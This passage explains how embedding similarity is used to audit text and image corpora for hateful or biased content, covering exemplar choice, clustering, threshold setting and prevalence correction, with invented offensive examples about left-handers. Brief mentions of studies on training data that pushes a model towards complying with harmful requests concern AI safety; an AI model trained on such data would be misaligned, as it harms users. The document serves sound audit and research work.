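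If a topic has two words, the list has two keywords, and the four cosines are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, then Sim₁ is their mean, 0.3, and Sim₂ is their maximum, 0.9. B₁ therefore works like the mean rule for similarity scores and B₂ like the nearest-exemplar rule, so B₂ tends to rise when each topic has more words.

Topics in the European-language datasets often concerned immigrants and refugees, while those in the Arabic and Indonesian datasets concerned other cultural, social and religious disputes. An auditor who used the Italian dataset, which was collected with only five keywords, would mostly measure hostility to migrants.

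For two datasets, Ousidhoum and colleagues replaced the general keyword list with the terms that the datasets' makers had used. The scores changed by 0.03 at most, which they took as a sign that hate speech datasets are very similar despite their different collection methods. The metrics may instead respond only weakly to the keywords. Changing the number of topics had a much larger effect on the French dataset, whose B₁ was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred.

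A similar doubt applies to their Arabic results. A dataset about religious sects scored 0.72 against religious keywords and 0.75 against gendered ones. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest the dataset may contain targets its makers overlooked. But the gendered keywords also gave the highest score in the other two Arabic datasets, so the keyword list or the word embeddings could explain the result.

Sentence encoders have since made the topic model unnecessary, because they can place whole posts and exemplars in the same space. The basic idea is still useful for checking borrowed exemplars. If they all lie very close to the words their collectors searched for, the auditor should look for more exemplars elsewhere.

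### Exemplars learned from rated photographs

The "Question 16" method of Schramowski and colleagues turns human ratings into exemplars. It uses a database of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated on a scale from immoral to moral. The researchers treated the 962 images with low average ratings as inappropriate and the 712 with high ratings as acceptable, and left out the rest. They embedded a short sentence for each class with CLIP, then adjusted the two embeddings, without changing CLIP, so that photographs would have a higher cosine similarity to their own class's embedding than to the other. A new image gets the label of the closer embedding.

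In tests on photographs held back from the tuning, the best version was right 96 percent of the time. About 60 photographs were enough to reach 90 percent with the stronger versions of CLIP. These tests left out the 1,267 images with middling ratings, so they show how well the method handles clear cases.

Schramowski and colleagues then applied the method to two popular image datasets, using only photographs with very low ratings as inappropriate examples. It flagged 40,501 of the 1.33 million images in ImageNet (3.0 percent) and 43,395 of the 1.74 million in OpenImages (2.5 percent). The flagged ImageNet images included swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms and a picture of an injured woman that an earlier survey by hand had missed. But the method also flagged 797 images of gas masks, 783 of guillotines, 554 of ticks and 397 of spiders. The researchers accept that most of these objects may be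 suitable for training a general object classifier. They advise dataset makers to inspect and describe flagged images but don't recommend deleting particular ones.

Newer systems often compare content directly with real examples, as TikTok's does with its seed videos. Real examples are easier to inspect than tuned vectors, whose flaws nobody can see by looking at them. A moderator can watch a seed video and replace it if it's a bad example.

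### Why one centroid may resemble none of the abuse

Abusive texts don't necessarily resemble one another. Bertram and colleagues compared the posts in their nine German datasets using an older kind of embedding based on which words occur together. In six of the nine, abusive posts were on average slightly more similar to neutral posts than to other abusive posts. In GermEval 2018, for example, the average cosine was 0.41 with neutral posts and 0.39 with other abusive posts. The researchers also embedded the posts with a German version of BERT, averaged the embeddings of each class and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The abusive classes didn't form a group of their own, but the researchers warn that reducing 768 dimensions to two limits what the plot can show.

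The centroid of varied exemplars can lie far from all of them. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so an angle describes its direction. Three sexist insults lie at 0°, 10° and 20°, and three calls to expel migrants lie at 80°, 90° and 100°. The centroid of all six lies at 50°, 30° from the nearest exemplar. With this single centroid, a sober news report about women migrants at 45° scores higher than a sexist insult at 5°.

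The usual remedy is to divide the exemplars into k clusters, compute a centroid for each, and keep an entry's highest cosine:

score(x) = the largest of cos(x, c₁), …, cos(x, cₖ)

| Clusters | Centroids | Insult at 5° | News report at 45° | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50° | 0.707 | 0.996 | News report |
| 2 | 10° and 90° | 0.996 | 0.819 | Insult |
| 6 | One per exemplar | 0.996 | 0.906 | Insult |

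In the table, moving from one cluster to two reverses the ranking. Using one cluster is the same as the centroid rule, and giving each exemplar its own cluster is the same as the nearest-exemplar rule. Between these extremes, the number of clusters determines where a score falls between the scores from the two rules.

A single centroid represents the rarer kind of abuse less well when the exemplars are split unevenly between kinds. If 90 exemplars lay at 10° and only 10 at 90°, the centroid would point towards 16°. An exact copy of one of the 10 would then have a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the centroid. With two clusters, the copy would score 1, because the size of a cluster doesn't affect its centroid's direction.

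### How the algorithms form clusters

The most common algorithm is k-means, for which the auditor chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. It works as follows:

1. Pick k starting centres, for example k randomly chosen exemplars.
2. Assign every exemplar to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the exemplars assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no exemplar changes cluster.

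When two vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × their cosine, so the nearest centre is also the most similar one. To keep this true, the auditor should rescale the centres to length 1 each time they move. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters, so auditors normally run the algorithm many times and keep the best result. Every exemplar ends up in a cluster, including any that don't belong in the set.

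Density-based methods, such as DBSCAN, find crowded regions. The auditor sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An exemplar with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point, and core points within one radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Any other exemplar joins a cluster if it is within the radius of a core point, and otherwise counts as noise.

DBSCAN doesn't need k, but its results depend just as much on the radius. If the radius is too small, most exemplars are treated as noise, and if it is too large, they all merge into one cluster. When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the distances between them are similar, so a small change in the radius can be enough to switch between these outcomes. DBSCAN can also form long, chain-like clusters whose ends have little in common, and a centroid represents these poorly.

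Someone should read isolated exemplars before discarding them as noise. One might be a recipe mislabelled as offensive, but it might equally be the only example of abuse against a small group.

### How many clusters?

Auditors often choose k with an index that rewards compact, well-separated clusters. A common one is the silhouette. For a given exemplar, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

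silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The silhouette ranges from -1 to 1. In the example with two clusters, using 1 minus the cosine as the distance, the insult at 10° has an a of 0.015 and a b of 0.83, so its silhouette is 0.98. The auditor averages the silhouettes of all the exemplars for each k and picks the k with the highest average. The silhouette is undefined for k = 1 because there is no other cluster to compare with, so the auditor can't use it to decide whether to divide the exemplars at all.

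Different indices can give very different values of k. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, clustered 5,871 words and phrases that language models had produced when asked how Americans see groups such as nurses, immigrants and the rich. They computed many indices for every k from 2 to 60. The best k was 2 on six indices and 59 on five. They chose 59 to capture more of the variety in the stereotypes.

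That was reasonable for their purpose, but the indices didn't establish how many clusters to use. Both of the best-scoring values were at or next to an end of the range tested. Since 59 was one below the maximum, a wider search might have led to a higher number. Not all 59 clusters were meaningful, either. Two reflected the form of the words, such as a shared "un" at the start, and nine had mixed content.

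Nicolas and Caliskan used the clusters mainly to identify broad themes, such as morality, ability and health. They then measured those themes with dictionaries validated in other research, which covered between 88 and 94 percent of the models' answers. An auditor who computes scores directly from cluster centroids has no second method to rely on, and changing k can change the ranking, as the news report example shows.

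Reading the clusters helps more than adding another index. Nicolas and Caliskan looked at the phrases closest to each centre to decide what the cluster was about. An auditor can do the same with exemplars. If threats and stereotypes share a cluster, a larger k may be better. If two clusters differ only in punctuation, the auditor can merge them.

### Very small clusters and fewer dimensions

Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score can produce tiny clusters. In *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) studied r/TheRedPill, a Reddit forum known for its hostility to women. They selected the 216 words most strongly and frequently associated with women there, ran k-means 200 times for each setting, and kept the result with the highest silhouette score. The words formed 93 clusters, averaging 2.3 words each,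 and the 194 words associated with men formed 102 clusters, averaging 1.9. Some clusters contained a single word.

Such small groups are fine for exploring a forum's vocabulary, but in an exemplar set they would bring back most of the weaknesses of the nearest-exemplar rule, because one mislabelled text could have its own centroid. A minimum cluster size avoids this, but the auditor must then decide how to handle genuine abuse that is rare. Reporting its scores separately is safer than merging it into a large cluster, where it would have little effect on the centroid.

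Many analysts also reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, which speeds up the computation and can remove noise. Principal component analysis keeps only the few directions in which the embeddings differ most. But exemplars may differ most in subject or length, and the analysis may drop the direction that separates an attack from an angry argument. Plotting methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together but distort larger distances, so a wide gap on the plot may mean little. As a precaution, analysts can use the reduced embeddings only to assign exemplars to clusters, and compute the centroids and scores from the full embeddings.

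### Clustering the corpus instead

Clustering the exemplars changes the score of every entry. An auditor can also cluster the corpus, which doesn't change the scores but shows which kinds of text score high. For instance, if most of the high-scoring entries in a web corpus fall in a cluster of court reports, they are probably about abuse rather than abusive themselves.

The clusters in a corpus will mostly follow subject matter. Hate makes up a few percent of the entries at most, so k-means is unlikely to give it its own cluster, and racist posts about football may be grouped with other posts about football. A cluster's average score can therefore look harmless even if the cluster contains abuse. Mixing the exemplars into the corpus before clustering doesn't help much, because the corpus entries vastly outnumber them and determine the cluster centres.

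An auditor can also find abuse that the exemplars don't cover. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues supplied lists of words for women and men but no examples of abuse. Of the clusters associated with women, 26 percent concerned relationships, mainly sexual ones, and 12 percent concerned clothes and appearance. The clusters associated with men more often concerned power, war and violence. The method also found the forum's slang, such as "plate" for a person used for sex. A general list of slurs probably wouldn't include that word, and an auditor who found it could add posts that use it to the exemplar set.

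### Checking how far the rankings move

Since there is no uniquely correct set of exemplars, encoder or number of clusters, an auditor should score the corpus under several reasonable combinations and report how much the results change. A useful check would vary:

- the exemplars, by drawing random subsets, leaving out one source or target group at a time, and substituting a set that nobody collected by keyword
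- the encoder, using models from different developers
- the number of clusters, including k = 1, the value with the best silhouette and one cluster per exemplar
- the random starting centres, if the algorithm uses them

Four exemplar sets, three encoders and four values of k give 48 rankings. The auditor can compute them on a sample of entries if the corpus is very large. Ranks can be compared across encoders even though the encoders' cosines are on different scales.

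Spearman's rank correlation is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. If there are n entries and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, but ρ can be close to 1 even when the top entries have changed, which is where changes matter most. Suppose the entries in places 1 to 10 of a 1,000-entry ranking swap with those in places 11 to 20, and the rest stay put. Each of the 20 entries has moved ten places, so the sum of d² is 2,000 and ρ is still 0.99999, although none of the original top ten remains there. An auditor should therefore also report what share of the top entries two rankings have in common.

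Ferrer-Aran and colleagues ran a check of this sort by retraining their word embeddings four times, each time on a random half of the comments, and comparing the themes of the resulting clusters with the originals. The number of shared themes divided by the size of the smaller set averaged 0.83 for both women and men. They also changed the settings one at a time. Among the training settings, reducing the embeddings from 200 dimensions to 100 had the largest effect. Loosening the cut-off for which words to cluster also changed the themes. Running k-means 100 or 300 times instead of 200 made little difference.

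Those results are encouraging, but broad themes such as "power" are more stable than a ranking of individual entries would be, because two sets of clusters can share a theme without sharing any words. Changing one setting at a time also misses interactions between settings. For example, a value of k that works well with one encoder may work badly with another.

Agreement between rankings is weaker evidence if all the exemplar sets have the same flaw. Three datasets built from similar lists of slurs may produce nearly identical rankings that all fail to reflect hate expressed without slurs. Adding a set collected differently, such as Rahman and colleagues' pooled tweets, makes the check stricter.

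To compare two corpora, the auditor can count how often each one scores worse. Corpus A might score worse than corpus B in 40 of the 48 combinations, with all eight exceptions coming from the same encoder. A reader would learn much more from this than from a single pair of scores, and the auditor would know to examine that encoder next.

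## Where should the threshold lie, and what does the share of flagged entries mean?

The auditor flags every entry whose similarity score is above a threshold. The share of flagged entries can differ greatly from the share of offensive ones, because it depends on where the threshold lies and how often it misclassifies entries, as well as on what the corpus contains. In a corpus with little abuse, most of the flagged entries may be harmless.

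### Why no cosine value means "offensive"

Different encoders produce cosines in different ranges. According to the developers' notes, cosines range from about 0.7 to 1 for *multilingual e5 base* and from about 0.6 to 1 for *bge base en*, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly every entry with either encoder. The *bge base en* notes warn that a score above 0.5 doesn't mean two sentences are similar, and both sets of notes advise users to rely on the order of the scores instead of their size.

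*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* tested six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent with one encoder and 84.5 percent with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so changing the encoder can make the old threshold useless even when most of the ranking stays the same. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) found the same with two encoders and 18,785 idiom pairs.

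Those raters were also judging likeness of meaning, which is not the same as offensiveness.

The right threshold also depends on the exemplars. Adding exemplars can raise nearest-exemplar scores, and making them more varied can lower mean scores, so an old threshold might flag far too many entries or none. An auditor who changes the encoder, the exemplars or the scoring rule should set the threshold again.

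### Four ways to set a threshold

| Method | What the auditor fixes | What the flagged share means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | A cosine, such as 0.3 | Little, until someone labels a sample | Doesn't carry over to other encoders or exemplars |
| Calibrated cut-off | The precision or recall on labelled entries | The auditor can correct it into an estimate of prevalence | Needs labels, ideally from the corpus itself |
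| Percentile of a clean corpus | The share flagged in a harmless reference corpus | Anything above that share may be abuse | The reference may differ in subject, or contain abuse |
| Fixed top share | The share to flag | Nothing, because the auditor chose it | Flags as much of a clean corpus as of a vile one |

Fixed cut-offs are common in building image datasets, where developers use CLIP to discard pictures that don't match their captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) lists a cut-off of 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of its successor, LAION-5B. According to *ReSpec* (2025), LAION-5B also used 0.26, depending on the language of the text. DataComp kept the top 30 percent of its image-caption pairs, which corresponded to a cosine cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger version. Using 0.281 with the larger version would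 therefore have kept less than 30 percent.

To set the threshold, an auditor labels entries from across the range of scores and picks the score whose mix of false alarms and misses best suits how the flags will be used. High precision matters most if software will delete the flagged entries unread. If people will review them, the auditor can accept more false alarms and aim for high recall.

A more general approach is to fit a curve that converts each cosine into the human rating it usually corresponds to. The curve only rises, so it can't reverse the order of two entries. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* fitted such curves on 5,749 other rated pairs. Before calibration, people had also rated at least 0.8 between 29 and 73 percent of the pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8. Calibration raised this share to between 79 and 86 percent for every encoder. But on two datasets that people had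 rated under different instructions, the calibrated scores differed from the human ratings by 0.06 to 0.14 on average. For a bias audit, the curve should be fitted to offensiveness ratings of text like the corpus.

Some methods have a threshold that is easy to miss. Schramowski and colleagues had to decide how low a photograph's average rating must be for it to count as inappropriate, even though their method needed no cosine cut-off. They lowered that limit from 2.5 to 1.5 before scoring ImageNet and OpenImages.

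A clean reference corpus lets an auditor choose the rate of false alarms. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the reference scores, it flags 1 percent of the reference. If it then flags 3 percent of the corpus under audit, the extra two points may be abuse, but they may also come from longer entries or more discussion of religion. If 1 percent of the supposedly clean reference entries are abusive and score highest, the threshold rises to the level of that abuse, and the auditor will miss milder examples.

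The simplest rule is to flag a fixed share of the highest-scoring entries, which requires only a ranking. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) remove the 20 percent of training examples most aligned with unsafe answers. But the right share depends on the data. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a related score based on how far an example shifts a model's internal activations towards compliance. They took 10,000 examples from each of two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and removed the top-scoring 20 percent. Before this training, Llama 3 complied with 13 percent of the harmful requests in one test. It complied with 14 percent after training on the remaining Alpaca examples, but with 60 percent after training on the remaining Dolly examples.

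### A threshold tested on labelled images

González-Pizarro and Zannettou calibrated a cut-off in their study of antisemitic and Islamophobic images. They drew ten of their 420 hateful phrases at random. For each phrase, they sampled 50 images from each of four ranges of cosine similarity: below 0.2, 0.2 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.3, and 0.3 to 0.4. They labelled all 2,000 images themselves and found 291 hateful ones, or 14.55 percent.

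They then tried a range of thresholds and chose 0.3. Averaged over the ten phrases, this threshold gave an accuracy of 0.84, a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.58. Accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, is the least informative of these measures, because flagging nothing would have been correct for 1,709 of the 2,000 images, an accuracy of 0.85.

By design, a quarter of the images came from the top range, so the threshold flagged about 500.

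| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 235 | 56 | 291 |
| Not hateful | 265 | 1,444 | 1,709 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The false-positive rate, the share of harmless images that the threshold flags, is 265 / 1,709, or 15.5 percent. These results may slightly overstate the threshold's accuracy, because the researchers chose it using the same images they tested it on. They also point out that the makers of LAION-400M chose 0.3, but this is weak support because LAION-400M used the cut-off to check whether captions described pictures.

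### What happens when offensive entries are rare

Few collections are 15 percent hateful, and precision falls as hate becomes rarer. Write π for the prevalence, the true share of offensive entries. Then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

If 1 percent of 10,000 images were hateful, a threshold with the error rates above would flag 80 of the 100 hateful images and about 1,530 of the 9,900 others, giving a precision of 5 percent. If 0.1 percent were hateful, precision would be 0.5 percent.

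The error rates from the labelled sample don't apply to the whole collection, although this calculation assumes they do. González-Pizarro and Zannettou report that 40 percent of the cosines between the ten phrases and all the images were below 0.2, and another 50 percent were between 0.2 and 0.25. Only about 10 percent were higher, but half of the labelled images came from that range. Since a threshold of 0.3 can flag at most a tenth of all phrase-image pairs, its false-positive rate across the collection can't plausibly be 15.5 percent.

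The remedy is to weight each labelled image by the number of pairs it represents. The study doesn't give the share of cosines above 0.3, so suppose it was 1 percent, which leaves 9 percent between 0.25 and 0.3. Suppose also that all 56 missed images came from the lower range.

- Hateful pairs above the threshold make up 47 percent of 1 percent, or 0.47 percent of all pairs.
- Hateful pairs below it make up 56/500 of 9 percent, or about 1 percent of all pairs.

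Recall then falls from 0.80 to 0.32 and the false-positive rate from 15.5 to 0.5 percent. Precision stays at 0.47 because all the flagged images came from the same score range and have the same weight. Recall would be even lower if some of the missed images came from lower score ranges, because a hateful image scoring between 0.2 and 0.25 would count fifty times as much as one scoring above 0.3.

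The researchers also checked precision on the full collection. They flagged any image with a cosine of at least 0.3 with any of the 420 phrases, which gave about 92,000 images, and labelled a random 2,000. Of these, 27.6 percent were hateful, much better than 5 percent but well below the 47 percent from the first test. Precision probably fell partly because each harmless image now had 420 chances to match a phrase, and partly because phrases matching many images dominated the new sample, whereas the first test weighted all ten phrases equally.

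Requiring at least ten matching phrases raised the precision to 54 percent but excluded more than half of the hateful images. By these figures, about 25,000 of the 92,000 images were hateful, compared with about 11,500 of the 21,000 that passed the stricter rule. The rule's precision was also lower for Islamophobic images (0.43) than for antisemitic ones (0.57), so comparing the raw numbers flagged for each would overstate the Islamophobic share.

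### From a flagged share to an estimated prevalence

An auditor who knows how often the threshold errs can use simple algebra to estimate prevalence from the flagged share. The calculation uses sensitivity (Se), which is another name for recall, and specificity (Sp), the share of harmless entries that the threshold does not flag. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − Sp.

The flagged entries consist of offensive entries that the threshold caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. The flagged share q is therefore

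q = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

q − (1 − Sp) = π × (Se + Sp − 1)

and dividing by the bracket on the right gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, to correct a flagged share for false positives and missed cases. Suppose a threshold with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3 percent of a corpus. The estimated prevalence is (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 1.3 percent, less than half the flagged share.

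The correction sometimes barely changes the flagged share. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to an automated search for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The search flagged 26.1 percent of the add-ons, with a sensitivity of 0.825 and a specificity of 0.942. The corrected figure was 26.5 percent, because missed flaws and false alarms were almost equal in number.

The correction can also raise an estimate greatly. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-facing agents. If such a judge flagged 10 percent of conversations with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 50 percent. The judge flagged nothing in one of the study's datasets, but we can infer very little from that about how many defects the dataset contained. Similarly, we can infer very little about how many biased entries a corpus contains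 when none pass the threshold.

### When the correction becomes unstable

If abuse is rare, a small error in the specificity can shift the estimated prevalence by more than the estimate itself. Suppose the auditor in the example above measured the specificity of 0.98 on 500 harmless entries. The 95 percent margin of error is then about 1.2 percentage points either way. The estimated prevalence is 2.8 percent if the specificity is at the top of that range, and slightly negative if it is at the bottom.

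The estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the false-positive rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero. Such a zero means that the threshold is too crude to measure the prevalence, so it does not show that the corpus is clean.

The formula also becomes unreliable when the threshold barely separates offensive entries from harmless ones. Its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.8, J is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. At J = 0, the threshold flags offensive and harmless entries at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that the variance of the estimate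 grows in proportion to 1/J².

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) counts police crash reports that mention pregnancy, which are very rare. According to the study, when only around one report in a thousand is a true case, even a very good specificity produces more false positives than true cases. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports picked out by a first screen, among which true cases were more common, and separately estimated how many the screen had missed. An auditor could likewise correct only within the high-scoring part of a corpus and label a random sample of the rest to estimate what the scores missed.

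Counting the offensive entries in a random sample can give a more precise estimate of prevalence than correcting the flagged share with the formula. If an auditor labels 3,000 random entries and the true prevalence is 1.3 percent, the count has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the auditor instead uses the same labels to measure sensitivity and specificity, and then corrects the flagged share, the margin is about 0.7 points.

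A method called PPI++, which Fiedler compares with the formula, starts from the direct count and uses the scores only to adjust it:

estimate = offensive share of the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of the corpus − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose 1.5 percent of a random sample is offensive and the threshold flags 3.6 percent of it, compared with 3 percent of the whole corpus. The sample seems to contain slightly too many high-scoring entries, since its flagged share is 0.6 points higher. With a λ of 0.3, the estimate falls to 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.32 percent. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the flags are uninformative, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the direct count.

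Whichever estimate the auditor uses, its margin of error should include the uncertainty from the labelled sample. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which redraws the samples at random thousands of times and recalculates the estimate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redrew whole papers instead of single comments. An auditor who has split documents into chunks should likewise redraw whole documents, because chunks from the same document tend to be alike.

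### How an uncorrected share can rank two corpora wrongly

If the threshold has the same error rates in two corpora and J is above zero, the corpus with the larger share of offensive entries will also have the larger flagged share, but the gap will look too small. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, corpora with prevalences of 1 and 4 percent have flagged shares of 5.75 and 8 percent, so a fourfold difference in prevalence appears as a 1.4-fold difference in flagged share. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives this effect for collections of molecules and shows that it is worst when the thing being counted is rare.

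Error rates usually differ between corpora, which can make a ranking by share of flagged entries wrong. Suppose corpus A contains many news reports about hate crimes, which lie close to the exemplars, and corpus B contains none. Suppose also that the sensitivity is 0.80 in both.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 2% | 4% |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Flagged share | 6.5% | 4.2% |
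| Corrected with its own specificity | 2% | 4% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.97 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Corpus A has a larger share of flagged entries than the other corpus, although it contains half as much abuse. Correcting both shares with one pooled specificity makes the comparison less accurate, so each corpus needs its own labelled sample.

*AraCrypto-ML* (2026) gives a real example of a reversal, though between categories of text rather than corpora. A model labelled 23.9 percent of a set of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency as promotional and 23.3 percent as educational. Correction changed these shares to 15.0 and 19.5 percent, putting educational posts ahead. The result also depended on whose labels served as the standard. With one annotator's labels alone, the educational share fell to 12.7 percent.

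Fiedler found a more serious failure when an AI judge marked two language models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing the first model's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for the second's. Correcting both models' marks with the same error rates put the first model 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put the first model ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

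## Does closeness to offensive text mean that a text is offensive?

Closeness to offensive text does not reliably mean that a text is offensive. A high cosine similarity means that two texts are alike in the features the encoder has learned to represent, which are mostly subject and wording. A court report or an apology can therefore be close to an abusive example, and a politely worded insult can be far from it.

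### What encoders learn

Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a web page that answers it. Each training step adjusts the encoder to raise the question's cosine similarity with its own page and lower its similarity with other pages. Most of those other pages are about something else, so the subject is usually enough to identify the right page, and encoding the writer's attitude as well would help little.

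*Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such training leaves encoders weak at capturing what a text implies but doesn't state. The paper compares 14 encoders with a much simpler method that only registers which words a text contains. On posts expressing implicit hate, the simple method was right 59.6 percent of the time and the encoders between 59.5 and 67.1 percent. On a dataset of socially biased posts, the simple method was right 80.7 percent of the time and the best encoder 85.4 percent. The encoders' advantage was larger on some other tasks, such as identifying the political leaning of news articles, where the simple method was right 41.6 percent of the time and an encoder built on a large language model 71.5 percent.

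Shared rare words may also raise the similarity between two texts more than they should. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) estimates that the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning falls by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubles, so it would be about 0.1 lower for a word 1,000 times as common. That estimate is for embeddings of single words in context. If embeddings of whole texts behave similarly, two posts that share a rare slur would look more alike than two posts that express the same contempt in everyday words.

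### Common confusions

Take the invented exemplar "Left-handers are lazy, so don't hire them". A similarity score could easily get each of these entries wrong:

| Confusion | Invented entry | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | "It's shameful to claim that left-handers are lazy." | False alarm |
| Quotation | "My old boss used to say, 'Left-handers are lazy.' I quit." | False alarm |
| Reporting | "A firm that called left-handers lazy and refused to hire them has paid a fine." | False alarm |
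| Negation | "Left-handers aren't lazy, so do hire them." | False alarm |
| Reclaimed word | "Cack-handed and proud! Our club meets on Tuesdays." | False alarm, if other exemplars use "cack-handed" as an insult |
| Dialect | "Ma wee brother's aye late, the daft lad." | False alarm, if many exemplars are in Scots |
| Polite contempt | "She's remarkably organised, considering which hand she writes with." | Miss |

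Text that condemns, quotes, reports or negates an offensive exemplar reuses its subject and many of its words. It differs in a few small words or in how it frames the insult, and these differences may barely change the embedding. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants for scholars produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the cosine to 0.98. *ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a tool for grouping students in classroom debates, reports the same problem with an OpenAI encoder, which gave a high similarity score to the claim that objects change shape and the claim that they don't. A language model that read the students' answers gave more reliable results.

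Whether it is a mistake to flag a quoted insult depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone checking children's reading material may want to find insults even when they are quoted.

"Cack-handed" is an old British word for left-handed that is also an insult. Left-handed people can use it with pride and outsiders with contempt, but the encoder receives only the text, which often doesn't reveal who wrote it.

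Dialect can make scores too high or too low. If the exemplars contain a lot of Scots, harmless Scots may score high. But an encoder trained on little Scots might place a real Scots insult far from exemplars in standard English. Sun and colleagues warn that embeddings may systematically disadvantage African American English because high-status language varieties dominate models' training text.

The polite remark contains no insult and doesn't name left-handers, so readers have to infer the slight. Adding polite exemplars would help detect similar remarks, but it might also flag sincere compliments.

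### When wording and stance conflict

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested how wording and stance affect embedding similarity. They had GPT-4o rewrite opinions from online deliberations in two ways. One rewrite expressed the same opinion in different words, and the other reversed the opinion while keeping most of the words, for instance by changing "legal" to "illegal". In that example, the reversed opinion had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, compared with 0.82 for the paraphrase.

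Across 875 opinions, the best of four encoders placed the faithful paraphrase closer 48.3 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. The other three did so 26.7, 8.2 and 6.3 percent of the time.

Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting each embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. One part, s, carries the writer's stance, and the other, r, carries everything else. For embeddings of length 1,

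cos(x, y) = s(x) · s(y) + r(x) · r(y)

The cosine simply adds the two terms. If the texts differ mainly in r, the second term decides which pair looks closer.

In ordinary writing the two terms often agree, because people who share an opinion tend to share vocabulary. Participants in the same deliberations approved of the statements closest to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than those furthest from it. So closeness to abuse is informative when abusive and acceptable entries also differ in subject and wording. It is least informative for entries such as condemnations, which share their subject and wording with the exemplars. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites to be difficult, so the error rates on them don't predict how often a score would fail on a typical web corpus.

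### The pull of names

*What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) made 20 versions of each of a set of short film plots by replacing the names of people and countries with random ones and leaving the rest unchanged. The average cosine similarity between versions was 0.742 with OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-3-small and 0.779 with the larger text-embedding-3-large. For book plots, the averages were 0.761 and 0.795. Across all 14 encoders, the averages for film plots ranged from 0.681 to 0.885.

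Manchanda and Shivaswamy treat any similarity below 1 as bias. That seems too strict, since a story set in Belgium differs from one set in France. How much a drop below 1 matters also depends on how similar two unrelated plots would be with the same encoder. Even so, names could easily distort an audit. If many exemplars attack one politician, the same insults aimed at somebody else may score lower.

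In a smaller demonstration, a man called Alejandro feeds an injured bird. Thirteen of the 14 encoders placed this story closer to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to a retelling in which the kind man is called Jelani. (The retelling changed other words too, so the names may not explain the whole difference.)

Their remedy is to have a language model remove names before encoding. An auditor looking for bias would have to do this selectively, because removing group names would hide the target of the abuse. Even a personal name can matter if the writer is using it to mock someone's ethnicity.

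### A benchmark with safe refusals

DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, provides the clearest comparison of similarity with classifiers. Each entry is a prompt with its response. In the easier version, each test mixes 66 to 97 unsafe examples from one of three datasets into 10,000 harmless conversations and uses 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same dataset as exemplars.

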